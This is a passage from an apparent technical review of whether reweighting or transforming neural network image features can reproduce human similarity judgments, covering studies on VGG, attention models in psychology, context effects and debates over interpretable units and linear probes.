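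Reweighting can only change the weight of individual features, which sometimes isn't enough even when the network has the right information. Suppose the furniture network had one feature for the sum of material and form and one for their difference, instead of a separate feature for each. The wooden chair is then (3, 1), the metal chair (−1, −3) and the wooden table (1, 3). Multiplying two objects' values on each feature gives −3 both times for the two chairs and 3 both times for the two wooden objects, so no positive weights can make the chairs more similar than the wooden objects. Subtracting the second feature from the first, however, gives 2 for each chair and −2 for the table, which separates the two kinds of furniture.

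A full linear transformation allows this kind of mixing. It replaces the list of weights with a square table of them, $W$, so that the similarity includes the product of every feature of one image with every feature of the other:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sum_l W_{kl}\, f_{ik} f_{jl}$$

With 4,096 features, the table has about 16.8 million entries. Gershman and Tenenbaum proposed a full table in 2015 for comparing phrases, but Peterson and colleagues used only one weight per feature so they would need less data and a lighter penalty. Attarian and colleagues thought one weight per feature was too restrictive, partly because the axes of a network's feature space are arbitrary.

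They tested several maps on their 112,784 comparisons of bird photographs. First they re-expressed VGG's features as principal components, which are mixtures of the original features ordered by how much they vary. They computed these from 23,400 other photographs of birds, and by varying how many components they kept, they could control the size of the map. They then modelled the chance that a person picks the first reference photograph rather than the second as a smooth function of the difference in similarity to the query:

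$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{q1} - s_{q2})}}$$

If the two similarities are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the first becomes much larger than the second. The chosen weights are the ones that made people's actual choices most probable.

VGG's raw similarities matched 67.8% of choices. Peterson and colleagues' method reached 78.0% on held-out comparisons, but Attarian and colleagues gave it an advantage by choosing its penalty on those same comparisons. The unconstrained table reached 90.3%. These scores are 36%, 56% and 81% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Keeping only 2,048 of the 4,096 components did not reduce accuracy.

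The unconstrained table also allows similarity to be asymmetric, as people's judgments can be, so that one bird can be more like a second than the second is like the first. Attarian and colleagues suggest that North Korea may seem more like China than China seems like North Korea, because people think of leadership in one case and size in the other. A symmetric table did better than one weight per component, and the unconstrained table did better still, so they concluded that asymmetry improves the prediction.

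But the tables in that comparison also differ in whether they can give negative weight to a direction in the feature space. The symmetric table can't, because they built it as $V^{\mathrm{T}}V$, which transforms both images in the same way and then takes their inner product. The unconstrained table can, so some of its advantage may come from negative weights rather than asymmetry. A symmetric table that allowed negative weights would separate the two explanations, but they didn't test one.

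The 90.3% also depends on how they divided the data. The largest map had about 185 weights for every comparison used in fitting, yet accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't fall as they added components. They suggest one reason is that a linear map, however large, can fit only certain patterns. But the dataset contains only 208 photographs, so the held-out comparisons involved bird photographs that were also used in fitting. Attarian and colleagues also describe dividing the data by comparison, not by trial, so the twelve comparisons from a trial with eight references may have been split between the fitting and test data. The map could then have predicted part of a person's answer from the rest of it. All the maps were less accurate on new photographs, but their ranking by accuracy stayed the same.

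### Narrowing the map to a few dimensions

Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, instead looked for the smallest number of dimensions that would predict the ratings. They passed VGG's 4,096 features through a single layer with between 1 and 64 outputs, each of which could combine any of the features. The predicted similarity of two photographs was the inner product of their outputs. They fitted the layer to the ratings of the same six image sets and tested it on photographs left out of the fit, so their scores aren't comparable with the pair-split scores above.

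Six dimensions gave an R² of about 0.60 for animals and 0.49 for the mixed set, higher than the raw scores of 0.58 and 0.37 from all 4,096 features. In most domains, the scores levelled off after 10 to 20 dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the animal score was 0.64, below the 0.74 from reweighting all the features and testing on new photographs.

How well reweighting works depends on which dimensions are reweighted. Jha and colleagues also reweighted VGG's 64 largest principal components, which gave 0.47 for animals and 0.31 for the mixed set. This did better than the bottleneck only for vegetables, by 0.32 to 0.30. The directions in which VGG's features vary most are evidently not the ones that matter most to people's ratings.

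Several of the fitted dimensions have a plausible meaning. Jha and colleagues rotated the bottleneck's outputs into uncorrelated components to make the dimensions easier to separate. For animals, the first component ran from non-mammals to mammals, and the fourth separated birds from the rest. In the mixed set, one component ran from inanimate objects to dogs and people, and another separated natural things from artificial ones. For vehicles, the second component separated water transport from land transport. The first seemed to track the number of wheels, but this reading is less certain, and the component accounted for only 12% of the variance. The same concepts appeared when they fitted the map to different subsets of the photographs, although they named the components by looking at how the pictures were arranged along them.

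Adding dimensions to the bottleneck produced finer distinctions. Two dimensions separated the animals only into primates and everything else, while six also produced groups for birds, rodents, wild cats and grazing animals, much like the tree built from people's own ratings.

Jha and colleagues conclude that the human representations measured by similarity ratings have far fewer dimensions than a network's features. The result supports this for broad divisions, which affect many pairs, but is weaker evidence about fine distinctions. A property that distinguishes two kinds of owl affects only a few of the 7,140 pairs, so a map with few dimensions can leave it out with almost no loss in R². Even a six-dimensional map has 24,576 weights to fit, six times as many as ordinary reweighting.

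### Removing features instead of weighting them

Pruning is the simplest form of reweighting, because each feature is either kept unchanged or removed. Tarigopula and colleagues removed VGG's features one at a time and recorded how much the match with human ratings fell or rose. They ranked the features by this effect, added them back starting with the most useful, and kept the set that gave the best match. This left about 560 to 830 of the 4,096 features, depending on the domain.

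On new photographs, the pruned features predicted similarity judgments better than the full set in all six domains. The R² rose from 0.61 to 0.75 for animals and from 0.29 to 0.38 for furniture. Tarigopula and colleagues also compared pruning with ridge regression, the bottleneck and a regression with non-negative weights, and pruning predicted better in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Reweighting the remaining features lowered the score in every domain. Much of the benefit of fitted weights may therefore come from suppressing irrelevant features, with little need to finely adjust the others. Truong and colleagues later pruned whole feature maps, the grids of activations that individual filters produce, which improved predictions in all six domains for every network they pruned.

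Tarigopula and colleagues also tested whether the altered networks could still name objects. The original VGG's top label was correct for 72.7% of ImageNet test photographs. Accuracy was between 56% and 66% after pruning, but at most 9.4% after ridge reweighting. Among non-animal photographs that either the original network or the one pruned for animals badly misclassified, the pruned network labeled 30% as animals, compared with 5% for the original.

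Ridge reweighting could have made naming accuracy collapse without destroying the information needed to name objects. Tarigopula and colleagues multiplied each activation by its ridge weight and passed the result to VGG's final layer without retraining it, so a negative weight turned evidence for a label into evidence against it. When they instead fitted non-negative weights and multiplied the activations by the square roots of those weights, as the similarity formula requires, accuracy was only slightly lower than after pruning.

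## The view that the concepts are present and only the emphasis differs

Fitting a weight changes how much a feature counts, but not what the feature responds to. Peterson and colleagues therefore see the large gain from fitting as encouraging. They argue that if weights alone bring a network's similarities so close to people's, the gap between the two "may be even smaller than we think". On this view, VGG already makes the distinctions that people make when they compare animals or chairs, and its raw similarities differ from human ones because they give those distinctions the wrong emphasis.

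### Features as ingredients

To score the label "zebra", VGG multiplies each of the 4,096 features in its last hidden layer by a weight specific to zebras and adds up the results. Every other label, such as "horse", has its own set of weights. In 2016, Peterson and colleagues therefore described the features as "the ingredients for a transformation that solves a problem". Calculating raw similarity omits this transformation and gives every feature a weight of 1.

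A feature can strongly affect a network's answers but barely affect its raw similarities. Suppose a stripe feature has the value 0.1 for every zebra, and the zebra label gives it a weight of 50. It adds 5 to the zebra score, as much as a feature with a value of 5 and a weight of 1. In the raw similarity of two zebras, however, the stripe feature contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the other feature contributes 5 × 5 = 25.

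The training labels are another reason to expect the wrong emphasis. VGG was trained to distinguish 1,000 very different kinds of object, while the people in each experiment mostly compared members of one domain. Peterson and colleagues expect some features to become more salient in a narrow comparison and others less so. A feature that separates furniture from animals is useful to the classifier but irrelevant when every picture shows furniture, and classifying 1,000 kinds of object does not particularly require emphasizing the features that make two chairs seem alike. However, this argument does not easily explain why fitting also raised the score a great deal on the mixed set, whose pictures cut across categories as the training labels do.

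Peterson and colleagues argue that if people used features that VGG lacked, matching their ratings would have required a nonlinear transformation that learned new features. That would have taken vastly more human judgments or a redesigned network. One weight per feature was enough, so the features must carry most of the relevant information. This does not show that they carry it in the form of human concepts, because a weighted sum over thousands of features can track a distinction that no single feature expresses.

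### Attention in human judgments

Psychologists were already using weights to explain how people's judgments change from task to task. Peterson and colleagues compare their fitted weights to the attention weights in a model by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* (1989), Nosofsky tested the model with 16 semicircles in four sizes, each containing a line at one of four angles. Neighbouring sizes differed by about 0.3 mm and neighbouring angles by 4 degrees, so students who saw a shape for 150 milliseconds often mistook it for another.

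One group of students had to name each shape's size and angle. Nosofsky used their mistakes to place the shapes on a two-dimensional map, with shapes that people often confused close together. Four other groups learned to sort the same shapes into two categories. For one group the rule depended on size, for another on angle, and for the other two on both. He then predicted their sorting from the map, using this formula for the distance between shapes $i$ and $j$:

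$$d_{ij} = \Big[\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im} - x_{jm}|^r\Big]^{1/r}$$

Here $x_{im}$ is the position of shape $i$ on dimension $m$, and $w_m$ is the attention that people give to that dimension. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so more attention to angle means less to size. Setting $r$ to 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance, which suited these shapes best. Similarity falls as distance grows:

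$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}^{\,p}}$$

The constant $c$ describes how well people can tell the shapes apart, and $p$ sets the shape of the decline.

A simplified example shows what attention does. A new shape has angle 2 and size 4. A known shape from the high-angle category has angle 3 and size 4, and one from the low-angle category has angle 2 and size 2. With equal weights, the new shape is 0.71 from the high-angle shape and 1.41 from the low-angle one, so the model tends to put it in the wrong category. If angle gets 0.9 of the attention, the distances become 0.95 and 0.63, and the model tends to put the new shape in the correct category, even though the shape's position on the map hasn't changed.

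When the attention weights could differ between tasks, the map from the naming task accurately predicted performance in all four sorting tasks. Each sorting task required only three new numbers: one attention weight, the constant $c$ and a bias towards one category. Nosofsky analysed only students who performed reasonably well, which excluded about half of those who sorted by angle. That probably removed many people who hadn't attended to the relevant dimension, so the attention effect may look clearer than it would in a full sample.

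The link to reweighting is close. With $r = 2$, the squared distance expands to

$$d_{ij}^2 = \sum_m w_m x_{im}^2 + \sum_m w_m x_{jm}^2 - 2\sum_m w_m x_{im} x_{jm}$$

and the last sum is the reweighted similarity that Peterson and colleagues fit. If the first two sums are the same for every image, the two formulas put pairs in the same order. The analogy is looser in other respects. Attention weights can't be negative, as some of Peterson and colleagues' weights are, and Nosofsky estimated one free weight per task where they estimated 4,096.

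Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, applied Nosofsky's model to a network's features. They used 302,778 human judgments of whether tiny, often ambiguous photographs showed a bird or a plane. The model compared each photograph with all the known birds and planes, using one attention weight per feature. It predicted the judgments better than any other model they tried and came close to the limit set by people's disagreements. But models that drew a simple boundary between the two categories, fitted to the same judgments, did nearly as well. The result supports flexible weights on network features more than it supports Nosofsky's formula.

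If weights express attention, the best weights for one task should often be wrong for another. Battleday and colleagues also fitted non-negative weights to similarity ratings of 60 birds and 60 planes, which raised R² in the network's deepest layer from 0.12 to 0.37. With these reweighted features, the attention model predicted people's bird-or-plane answers less well than before. They suggest that the fitting had removed features that matter little for similarity but help tell birds from planes. Peterson and colleagues had found a similar drop in 2016, when they trained a classifier to name 19 kinds of animal in new photographs. It scored 0.94 with VGG's original features and 0.89 with features reweighted for similarity.

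### Similarity depends on what people compare

Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) treats each object as a set of features. Shared features make two objects more similar and unshared ones make them less so, with each feature weighted by its salience. Even features that people name themselves need weighting under this model. Tversky had people list the features of various vehicles and used the lists to predict similarity ratings. Counting shared and unshared features gave a correlation of 0.72. Taking account of how many people mentioned each feature, and how many vehicles shared it, raised the correlation to 0.87. When he derived the features' weights from the similarity ratings themselves, it reached 0.94. That last figure is probably somewhat too high because the weights were fitted to the same ratings they predicted. Still, a poor match with equal weights doesn't mean that the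 features are unfamiliar to people.

Tversky also argued that a feature's salience depends on the other objects under consideration. Being real doesn't distinguish one zoo animal from another, but it does distinguish animals in a set that includes centaurs and mermaids. In one experiment, people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky proposed that Norway led people to group Sweden with Norway and Austria with Hungary, which made the features behind that grouping more important.

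Much of this change has a simpler explanation. People who thought Austria resembled a Nordic country could choose only Sweden in the first version, but could choose Sweden or Norway in the second. Sweden got 49% of the choices in the first version, and Sweden and Norway together got 40% in the second. The remaining 9-point shift is about three people in a group of 35.

In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) tested this explanation in four preregistered studies with faces and countries. They asked people to rank all the options as well as choose one, because splitting votes between two similar options doesn't change which of the original two ranks higher. The choices shifted as Tversky had predicted, though by less than in the original experiments. The average effect on the rankings across the four studies was small and statistically indistinguishable from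 zero. One study with faces found a clear effect, which they could not explain.

A related effect, which their studies did not cover, bears more directly on single domains. Tversky asked people to rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland or Brazil and Uruguay. Average similarity was higher when a list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. He argued that "European" adds nothing to similarity when every country is European, but counts as a shared feature once American countries appear. By the same reasoning, people comparing only animals should ignore what all animals have in common, while a network's raw similarities still include it unless researchers remove it. The effect was only modestly significant, so its support for the attention view is suggestive.

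In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that to call two things similar is to say almost nothing until someone specifies the respect in which they are similar. At an airport, a spectator may compare suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. Counting shared properties doesn't settle which suitcases are most alike, because if any collection of objects counts as a property, every pair in a world of $n$ objects shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. In a world of three chairs and a banana, two chairs share four properties, and so do a chair and the banana. If only some collections are real properties, something has to determine which ones count and how much. The psychologists Murphy and Medin concluded in 1985 that there is "no unique answer" to how similar one object is to another.

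If this view is right, no context-free similarity score can match people's judgments in every domain. Suppose people rely heavily on colour when they compare fruits and hardly at all when they compare furniture. Any fixed weight on colour will then be too low for fruits, too high for furniture, or both. So without reweighting, even a network with all the right features would predict human ratings poorly in some domain. The view also implies that the best weights will differ between domains, and Peterson and colleagues found that weights fitted to one domain usually predicted ratings in another poorly.

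If researchers can cite a change in context to choose new weights whenever a network disagrees with people, almost no result counts against the attention account. Nosofsky avoided this problem by keeping the map fixed and allowing only one attention weight to change in each sorting task. Reweighting a network involves thousands of weights per domain, so supporting the account requires evidence that the fitted weights do more than match the ratings used to choose them.

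### Weaker features and a second task

One check is to fit weights to features that should contain much less of the relevant information, as Peterson and colleagues did in 2016 for the animal photographs.

| Features | Raw R² | R² after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| CaffeNet | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| HOG and SIFT | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The hand-built HOG and SIFT features gained about 0.08 from fitting, while each network gained at least 0.37. (Peterson and colleagues label the fitted figure as SIFT alone, so the two numbers in the last row may describe slightly different features.) Fitting evidently couldn't supply the information missing from the hand-built features, so that information must have come from the networks.

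The comparison also helps address the concern about shared photographs in the pair-split test. If the high scores came mostly from learning which photographs people rate as unlike all the others, the hand-built features should have benefited too. The size of that benefit would depend on the number of features, since fewer weights leave less room to learn about individual photographs.

Peterson and colleagues' larger study tested the weights on a different task. They used weights fitted to the original ratings to predict similarities among 120 new photographs in each of the six domains. The k-means algorithm then divided each set into two, three or four groups, putting photographs with similar patterns of predicted similarity together. They also grouped the photographs using VGG's raw similarities, and repeated the procedure with HOG and SIFT. This gave 72 conditions with 40 people in each,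 or 2,880 people in total.

Participants learned the groups only from feedback. They saw one photograph at a time, pressed a key to guess its group, and then found out whether they were right. People should learn a grouping faster if it matches their sense of similarity. They learned groupings based on reweighted VGG features more easily than those based on raw features, and the advantage grew fastest early in the task. Quirks of the original photographs are unlikely to explain this, because both the photographs and the task were new.

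The effect was reliable but not large. Based on the published statistics, reweighting explains about 4.5% of the variation in accuracy left after accounting for the other factors in the design. The benefit also differed between domains. Peterson and colleagues don't report group sizes, which could matter because a learner who always guesses the largest group does better when the groups are very unequal.

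Reweighting HOG and SIFT features instead made the groupings harder to learn, apparently because it tuned the features to the original photographs in ways that did not carry over to new ones. This contrast is better evidence for the attention view than the gain with VGG alone, because the same procedure helped only when the features came from a trained network.

### Why a learned feature can have little effect on raw similarity

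Anyone who holds this view must also explain why a network would learn a distinction but represent it only faintly. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues with strings of ones and zeros, the easy fact accounted for far more of the variation in activations than the hard one, partly because the networks learned the easy fact first. When the researchers taught the hard fact first, the gap narrowed, but the easy fact still accounted for more of the variation.

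Frequency also mattered. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of equally difficult features, one present in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The networks identified both without error, yet the rarer feature accounted for less of the variation. Something similar could happen in an ImageNet classifier, because distinctions that matter only among chairs apply to only a small fraction of the training pictures.

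Similar differences appeared with images. The researchers trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in artificial pictures. Colour accounted for the most variation in the representations of ordinary convolutional networks, while shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers. Both kinds of network learned colour fastest. Two red objects of different shapes would therefore have a higher raw similarity in an ordinary convolutional network than in a ResNet, although both networks could report all three properties. However, ResNets stopped favouring shape when the pictures contained several objects and the questions had only two possible answers.

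A faint feature can still control what a network does. In one network trained on strings, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction that represented the hard fact. This reversed the network's answer about that fact for every string without changing its answers about the easy fact. The shift needed to reverse the answer was smaller for the hard fact than for the easy one, as one would expect if the hard fact's two values lay closer together in the activations.

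None of this shows that VGG has learned the distinctions people use for animals or furniture. Lampinen and colleagues knew what their networks had learned because they had trained the networks to output it, but nobody trained VGG to group animals into families.

### Weights that change with the context

If people change their emphasis from one comparison to the next, a model whose weights also change should predict their judgments better than one with fixed weights. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) built such a model for the odd-one-out task in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, using a fourth image as context. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A fixed model pairs the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the context image is a deer, people pick the canoe, because the other two images contain animals.

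Their model first applies a fixed linear map to each image's feature vector and scales the result to length 1. It then computes the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\mathrm{T}} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the mapped vector for image $i$. The table of weights $A_c$ is different for each context image, and a further map computes it from that image's own features. This is a full linear transformation that changes with the context, limited to at most 32 directions at a time.

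Born and colleagues tried this with three recent vision networks and with versions of each that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments. Each score is the percentage of held-out choices that the model matched.

| Network | No fitting | Fixed map | Context-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, trained on human judgments | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
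| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, trained on human judgments | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, trained on human judgments | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Born and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 15% over the fixed map, and the absolute gains are between 7 and 10 percentage points. Context helped the networks trained on human judgments about as much as it helped the original ones, so that training had not made context redundant.

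But the way Born and colleagues built the task makes the gain hard to interpret. Participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it, so they never picked an odd one out themselves. The researchers combined those two with each of the six rejected images and counted the rejected image as the odd one out. The central image serves as the context, so the correct answer is always the image that the person judged less similar to the context than the other two.

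A model could therefore do well by using one fixed measure of similarity and rejecting whichever image is least like the context. The context-dependent formula allows this. If one of the directions in $A_c$ is the context image's own feature vector, the similarity of two images includes the product of their similarities to the context, which is highest for the two images closest to it. The fixed map did not receive the context image. A fairer comparison would let a fixed map measure each image's similarity to the context, but Born and colleagues don't report one. They acknowledge that their construction may introduce regularities, and that it assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than like the rejected ones.

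They also point out that people can shift attention only among certain predetermined axes, whereas their model can reweight arbitrary directions in the feature space. In Nosofsky's experiment, these axes were size and angle. A model like theirs could just as easily stretch the map along a diagonal that mixes the two. Their model also has far more freedom to fit the data, since the function from a context image to its table has between about 9 and 19 million weights.

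## The view that fitting supplies structure the network lacks

When researchers fit weights to human ratings, those ratings become training data. The fitted score then measures a model built from both the network's features and thousands of human judgments, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. People's ratings contain a family tree of animals that VGG's raw similarities lack, and the tree appears once researchers fit the model to those ratings. Peterson and colleagues (2016) didn't say whether they drew the recovered tree from held-out predictions or from the weights fitted to every rating, which reached an R² of 0.91.

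In an extreme case, the ratings could supply all the structure. Suppose a network's only output for each of 120 photographs is a serial number, coded as a list of 120 values with a 1 in that photograph's place and 0 everywhere else. These features carry no information about what the picture shows, but a full linear transformation can still move each photograph to any point in a space of a few dimensions. Fitting the transformation to the ratings will produce points that match them, which is multidimensional scaling. Attarian and colleagues point out that multidimensional scaling works with some ratings missing but can't place a new picture. The serial numbers could therefore do well in a pair-split test but would fail completely in an image-disjoint one.

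Reweighting leaves much less room for the fit to supply structure. Two different serial numbers never have a 1 in the same place, so the products of their features are all zero and no choice of weights helps. Peterson and colleagues say that, as a control in 2016, they gave each animal photograph the features of another chosen at random and repeated the fit, which brought R² below 0.01. If that description is exact, the ratings alone can't have produced the score of 0.84. But in their larger study they describe a weaker control, shuffling the products for pairs, and the 2016 wording may be a loose account of the same procedure.

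### Categories that reweighted features miss

If a network already has people's categories, its weighted features should predict similarity about as well as the categories themselves do. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*. Sixteen people each spent an hour arranging 92 cut-out pictures of people, animals, natural objects and manufactured things on a screen, with similar pictures close together. Another 15 people described the pictures, which gave 212 labels for visible features such as "eye" and 197 for categories such as "animal". Another 14 judged which labels applied to each picture. Jozwik and colleagues then merged labels that nearly always went together, which left 120 dimensions in the feature model and 114 in the category model.

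Jozwik and colleagues fitted non-negative weights to both models and to every layer of AlexNet and VGG-16, holding out eight pictures at a time. Weighting improved the late layers of both networks, except for VGG-16's two layers of 4,096 units. One of those is the last hidden layer, where Peterson and colleagues had found a large gain on animals. The category model beat every layer of both networks and came close to the noise ceiling, which no layer reached. Adding categories to a network's features improved its predictions, but adding network features to the categories didn't help. Jozwik and colleagues concluded that the networks seem to lack information that the categories capture.

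Part of the gap may come from the fitting. The 84 pictures left for fitting make 3,486 pairs, fewer than the 4,096 weights needed for a hidden layer, while the category model needed only 114 weights. When Jozwik and colleagues added a 4,096-unit layer to the category model, its predictions got worse. The extra weights must have caused this, because extra information can't make predictions worse. Having fewer weights to fit may also be why the networks' final layers, which have 1,000 units, predicted best, whereas Peterson and colleagues had found a drop at AlexNet's outputs.

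People also supplied the contents of the category model, an advantage no image network could have. Fifteen of the 16 participants said they had arranged the pictures by category. The model shows how much of their judgments categories can explain, but it can't be computed from a picture.

Non-negative weights also can't combine units, so they may miss a category that many units encode jointly. Jozwik and colleagues cite earlier work in which AlexNet's features matched activity in the human inferior temporal cortex well only after researchers remixed them to emphasize the difference between animate and inanimate things. That difference was evidently decodable from the original features, because remixing could not have worked if they carried no trace of it. A critic can still argue that the remixing supplied the emphasis.

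The study is weaker evidence about single domains. The categories that predicted the judgments were broad, such as "face" or "artificial". A model built only from narrow categories, such as "great dane", did not significantly predict the judgments. Participants mostly said that within a category they judged similarity by shape and colour. The result therefore shows that reweighted features do not fully capture the divisions between kinds of object, but it is little evidence of how well they capture the differences between two birds.

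### Whether one unit stands for one property

The comparison with attention assumes that a weight applies to something a person could attend to, such as size or stripes. In a network, it applies to one unit. Attarian and colleagues object that the units of VGG's last hidden layer are an arbitrary choice of axes. Let $f$ be a picture's feature vector and $U$ the table of weights that turns it into label scores. Rotating the features with a matrix $Q$ gives $f' = Qf$, and the classifier can undo the rotation by using $U' = UQ^{\mathrm{T}}$:

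$$U'f' = UQ^{\mathrm{T}}Qf = Uf$$

The rotation leaves every label score and raw similarity unchanged because it preserves inner products. Reweighted similarities do change, as in the furniture example, where positive weights could no longer match the ratings after two features were replaced with their sum and difference. So two networks with identical answers and raw similarities can have different fitted scores. If nothing in training favours one set of axes over another, the weight on a given unit can't be attention to a property.

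Attarian and colleagues' results are consistent with this argument. They rotated VGG's features onto principal components and gave each of the 4,096 components a non-negative weight. This predicted people's choices between birds slightly better than Peterson and colleagues' method did on the original axes. The two methods also differed in their penalties and in whether weights could be negative, so the rotation alone may not explain the improvement, but good predictions evidently don't depend on using the original units.

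The algebra shows which networks would behave identically, but not which of them training is likely to produce. It applies exactly to purely linear layers, as *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains. VGG also sets each hidden unit's negative values to zero, which distinguishes the units' own axes from other directions. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, found that functions applied unit by unit in this way directly cause activations to line up with particular axes.

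Experiments on image networks support this reply. *Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many visual concepts matched single units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 units, then repeated the count after rotating the axes. The count would stay the same if interpretable directions were everywhere. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that rotation significantly reduced the number of concepts in both networks tested. Similar axes also recur across networks. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), copies of a small image classifier trained from different random starting points matched each other better unit by unit before rotation than after.

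But the preference for the original axes can be slight. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit in one language model with its most similar unit in another and measured how well the pairs correlated on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better than the random rotation in all 12 comparisons, but far worse than the best rotation the researchers could find.

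Other recent work on language models makes single units look more meaningful. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the units studied in a Qwen model have a single or clearly dominant role, though some are mixed. Part of its case is that the model needs only a small share of its units at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counters that this share comes from a single model, and that across 23 models the number of units needed grows with model size even as the share falls.

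Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One unit in a Llama model consistently promotes the name "John", both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A unit like this can be easy to interpret but still a poor guide to human similarity, because researchers compute similarity from activations. This one makes a text about hacking and a text about the Bible more alike, though few people would judge them similar.

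Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that early researchers found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Peterson and colleagues tested the original InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, so the finding supports the attention view more for newer networks than for the ones that produced the single-domain results. The question also remains open among researchers, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still treats units in vision models as frequently mixed and without privileged axes.

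*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, each unit would stand for exactly one underlying property of the data. Activations must be non-negative, training must favour small activations, and there must be exactly as many units as properties. VGG's last hidden layer can't meet the last condition, because it has 4,096 units and, under the paper's assumptions, a classifier with 1,000 labels can identify at most 999 properties. A weaker result, which allows more units than properties, shows that the part of an ideal classifier's activations that affects its answers is a linear mixture of the properties. In that case the properties would be in the network, but weighting single units would be the wrong way to find them.

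### What a negative weight means

Some of the weights in Peterson and colleagues' fitted animal model are negative, so sharing a feature can lower the predicted similarity. People can't pay a negative amount of attention to a feature, but a made-up example shows why fitting might still produce negative weights. Suppose one unit responds to both fur and stripes and another only to fur. A zebra has the values (2, 1), a horse (1, 1) and a striped fish (1, 0).

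| Pair | First product | Second product | Raw similarity | With weights 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, horse | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Zebra, striped fish | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Horse, striped fish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two horses | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If people in some task judged similarity by stripes, the zebra should be closer to the fish than to the horse. No positive weights can produce this order, because the second unit adds only to the similarity between the zebra and the horse. A weight of −1 on that unit cancels some of fur's contribution and gives the right order, but it also makes a horse more similar to a striped fish than to another horse.

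A full linear transformation would do better because it could subtract the second unit's value from the first, giving 1 for the zebra and the fish and 0 for the horse. In this example, the attention view is right that the network contains the information about stripes. But the negative weight is a crude substitute for mixing the two units, and doesn't measure how much emphasis people place on fur.

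Jozwik and colleagues found improvements in late layers without using negative weights, so the objection weakens the interpretation of Peterson and colleagues' published weights more than it weakens the finding that reweighting helps.

### Information that can be decoded but may not be used

A fitted similarity model resembles a linear probe, since both use answers from people to search for a readout of a network's features. Language model researchers have long debated how much a successful probe shows.

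A probe may learn the answers itself. For example, a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs could memorize the label for each word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers introduced control tasks to check for this. They give every word a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels and compare the two scores. If the probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, its success is weak evidence about the network. Peterson and colleagues' shuffled features are a similar control for similarity ratings, and their low score is some evidence that the structure comes from the network.

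Using only simple probes is another common safeguard, though *Before the Choice* (2026) cites an argument that simplicity alone doesn't justify conclusions about the network. Some limit is necessary because a network computes its features from the picture and can't add information that the pixels lack. If probes could be arbitrarily complex, the human concepts would count as present in the photograph itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes the presence of information from whether a linear map can extract it and how complex a probe it requires.

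Pohl and colleagues describe a reason to prefer linear readouts, which is that a single downstream unit could perform one. This reason doesn't fully apply to similarity, because VGG processes one picture at a time and never compares two, so no part of it computes the fitted score. At most, it could use the distinctions behind that score when it names objects.

Some decodable information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and later layers may never use it. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can remove the direction that a probe found and measure how the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that when Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021, probe accuracy did not reliably indicate how important a property was for the task.

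*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision networks that count objects, what probes can decode from a layer often doesn't match what affects the network's answer. These networks keep a separate vector for each patch of the picture. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors of patches that showed objects with vectors from another picture changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those patches, but replacing their vectors no longer affected the answer.

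### The animal classification check

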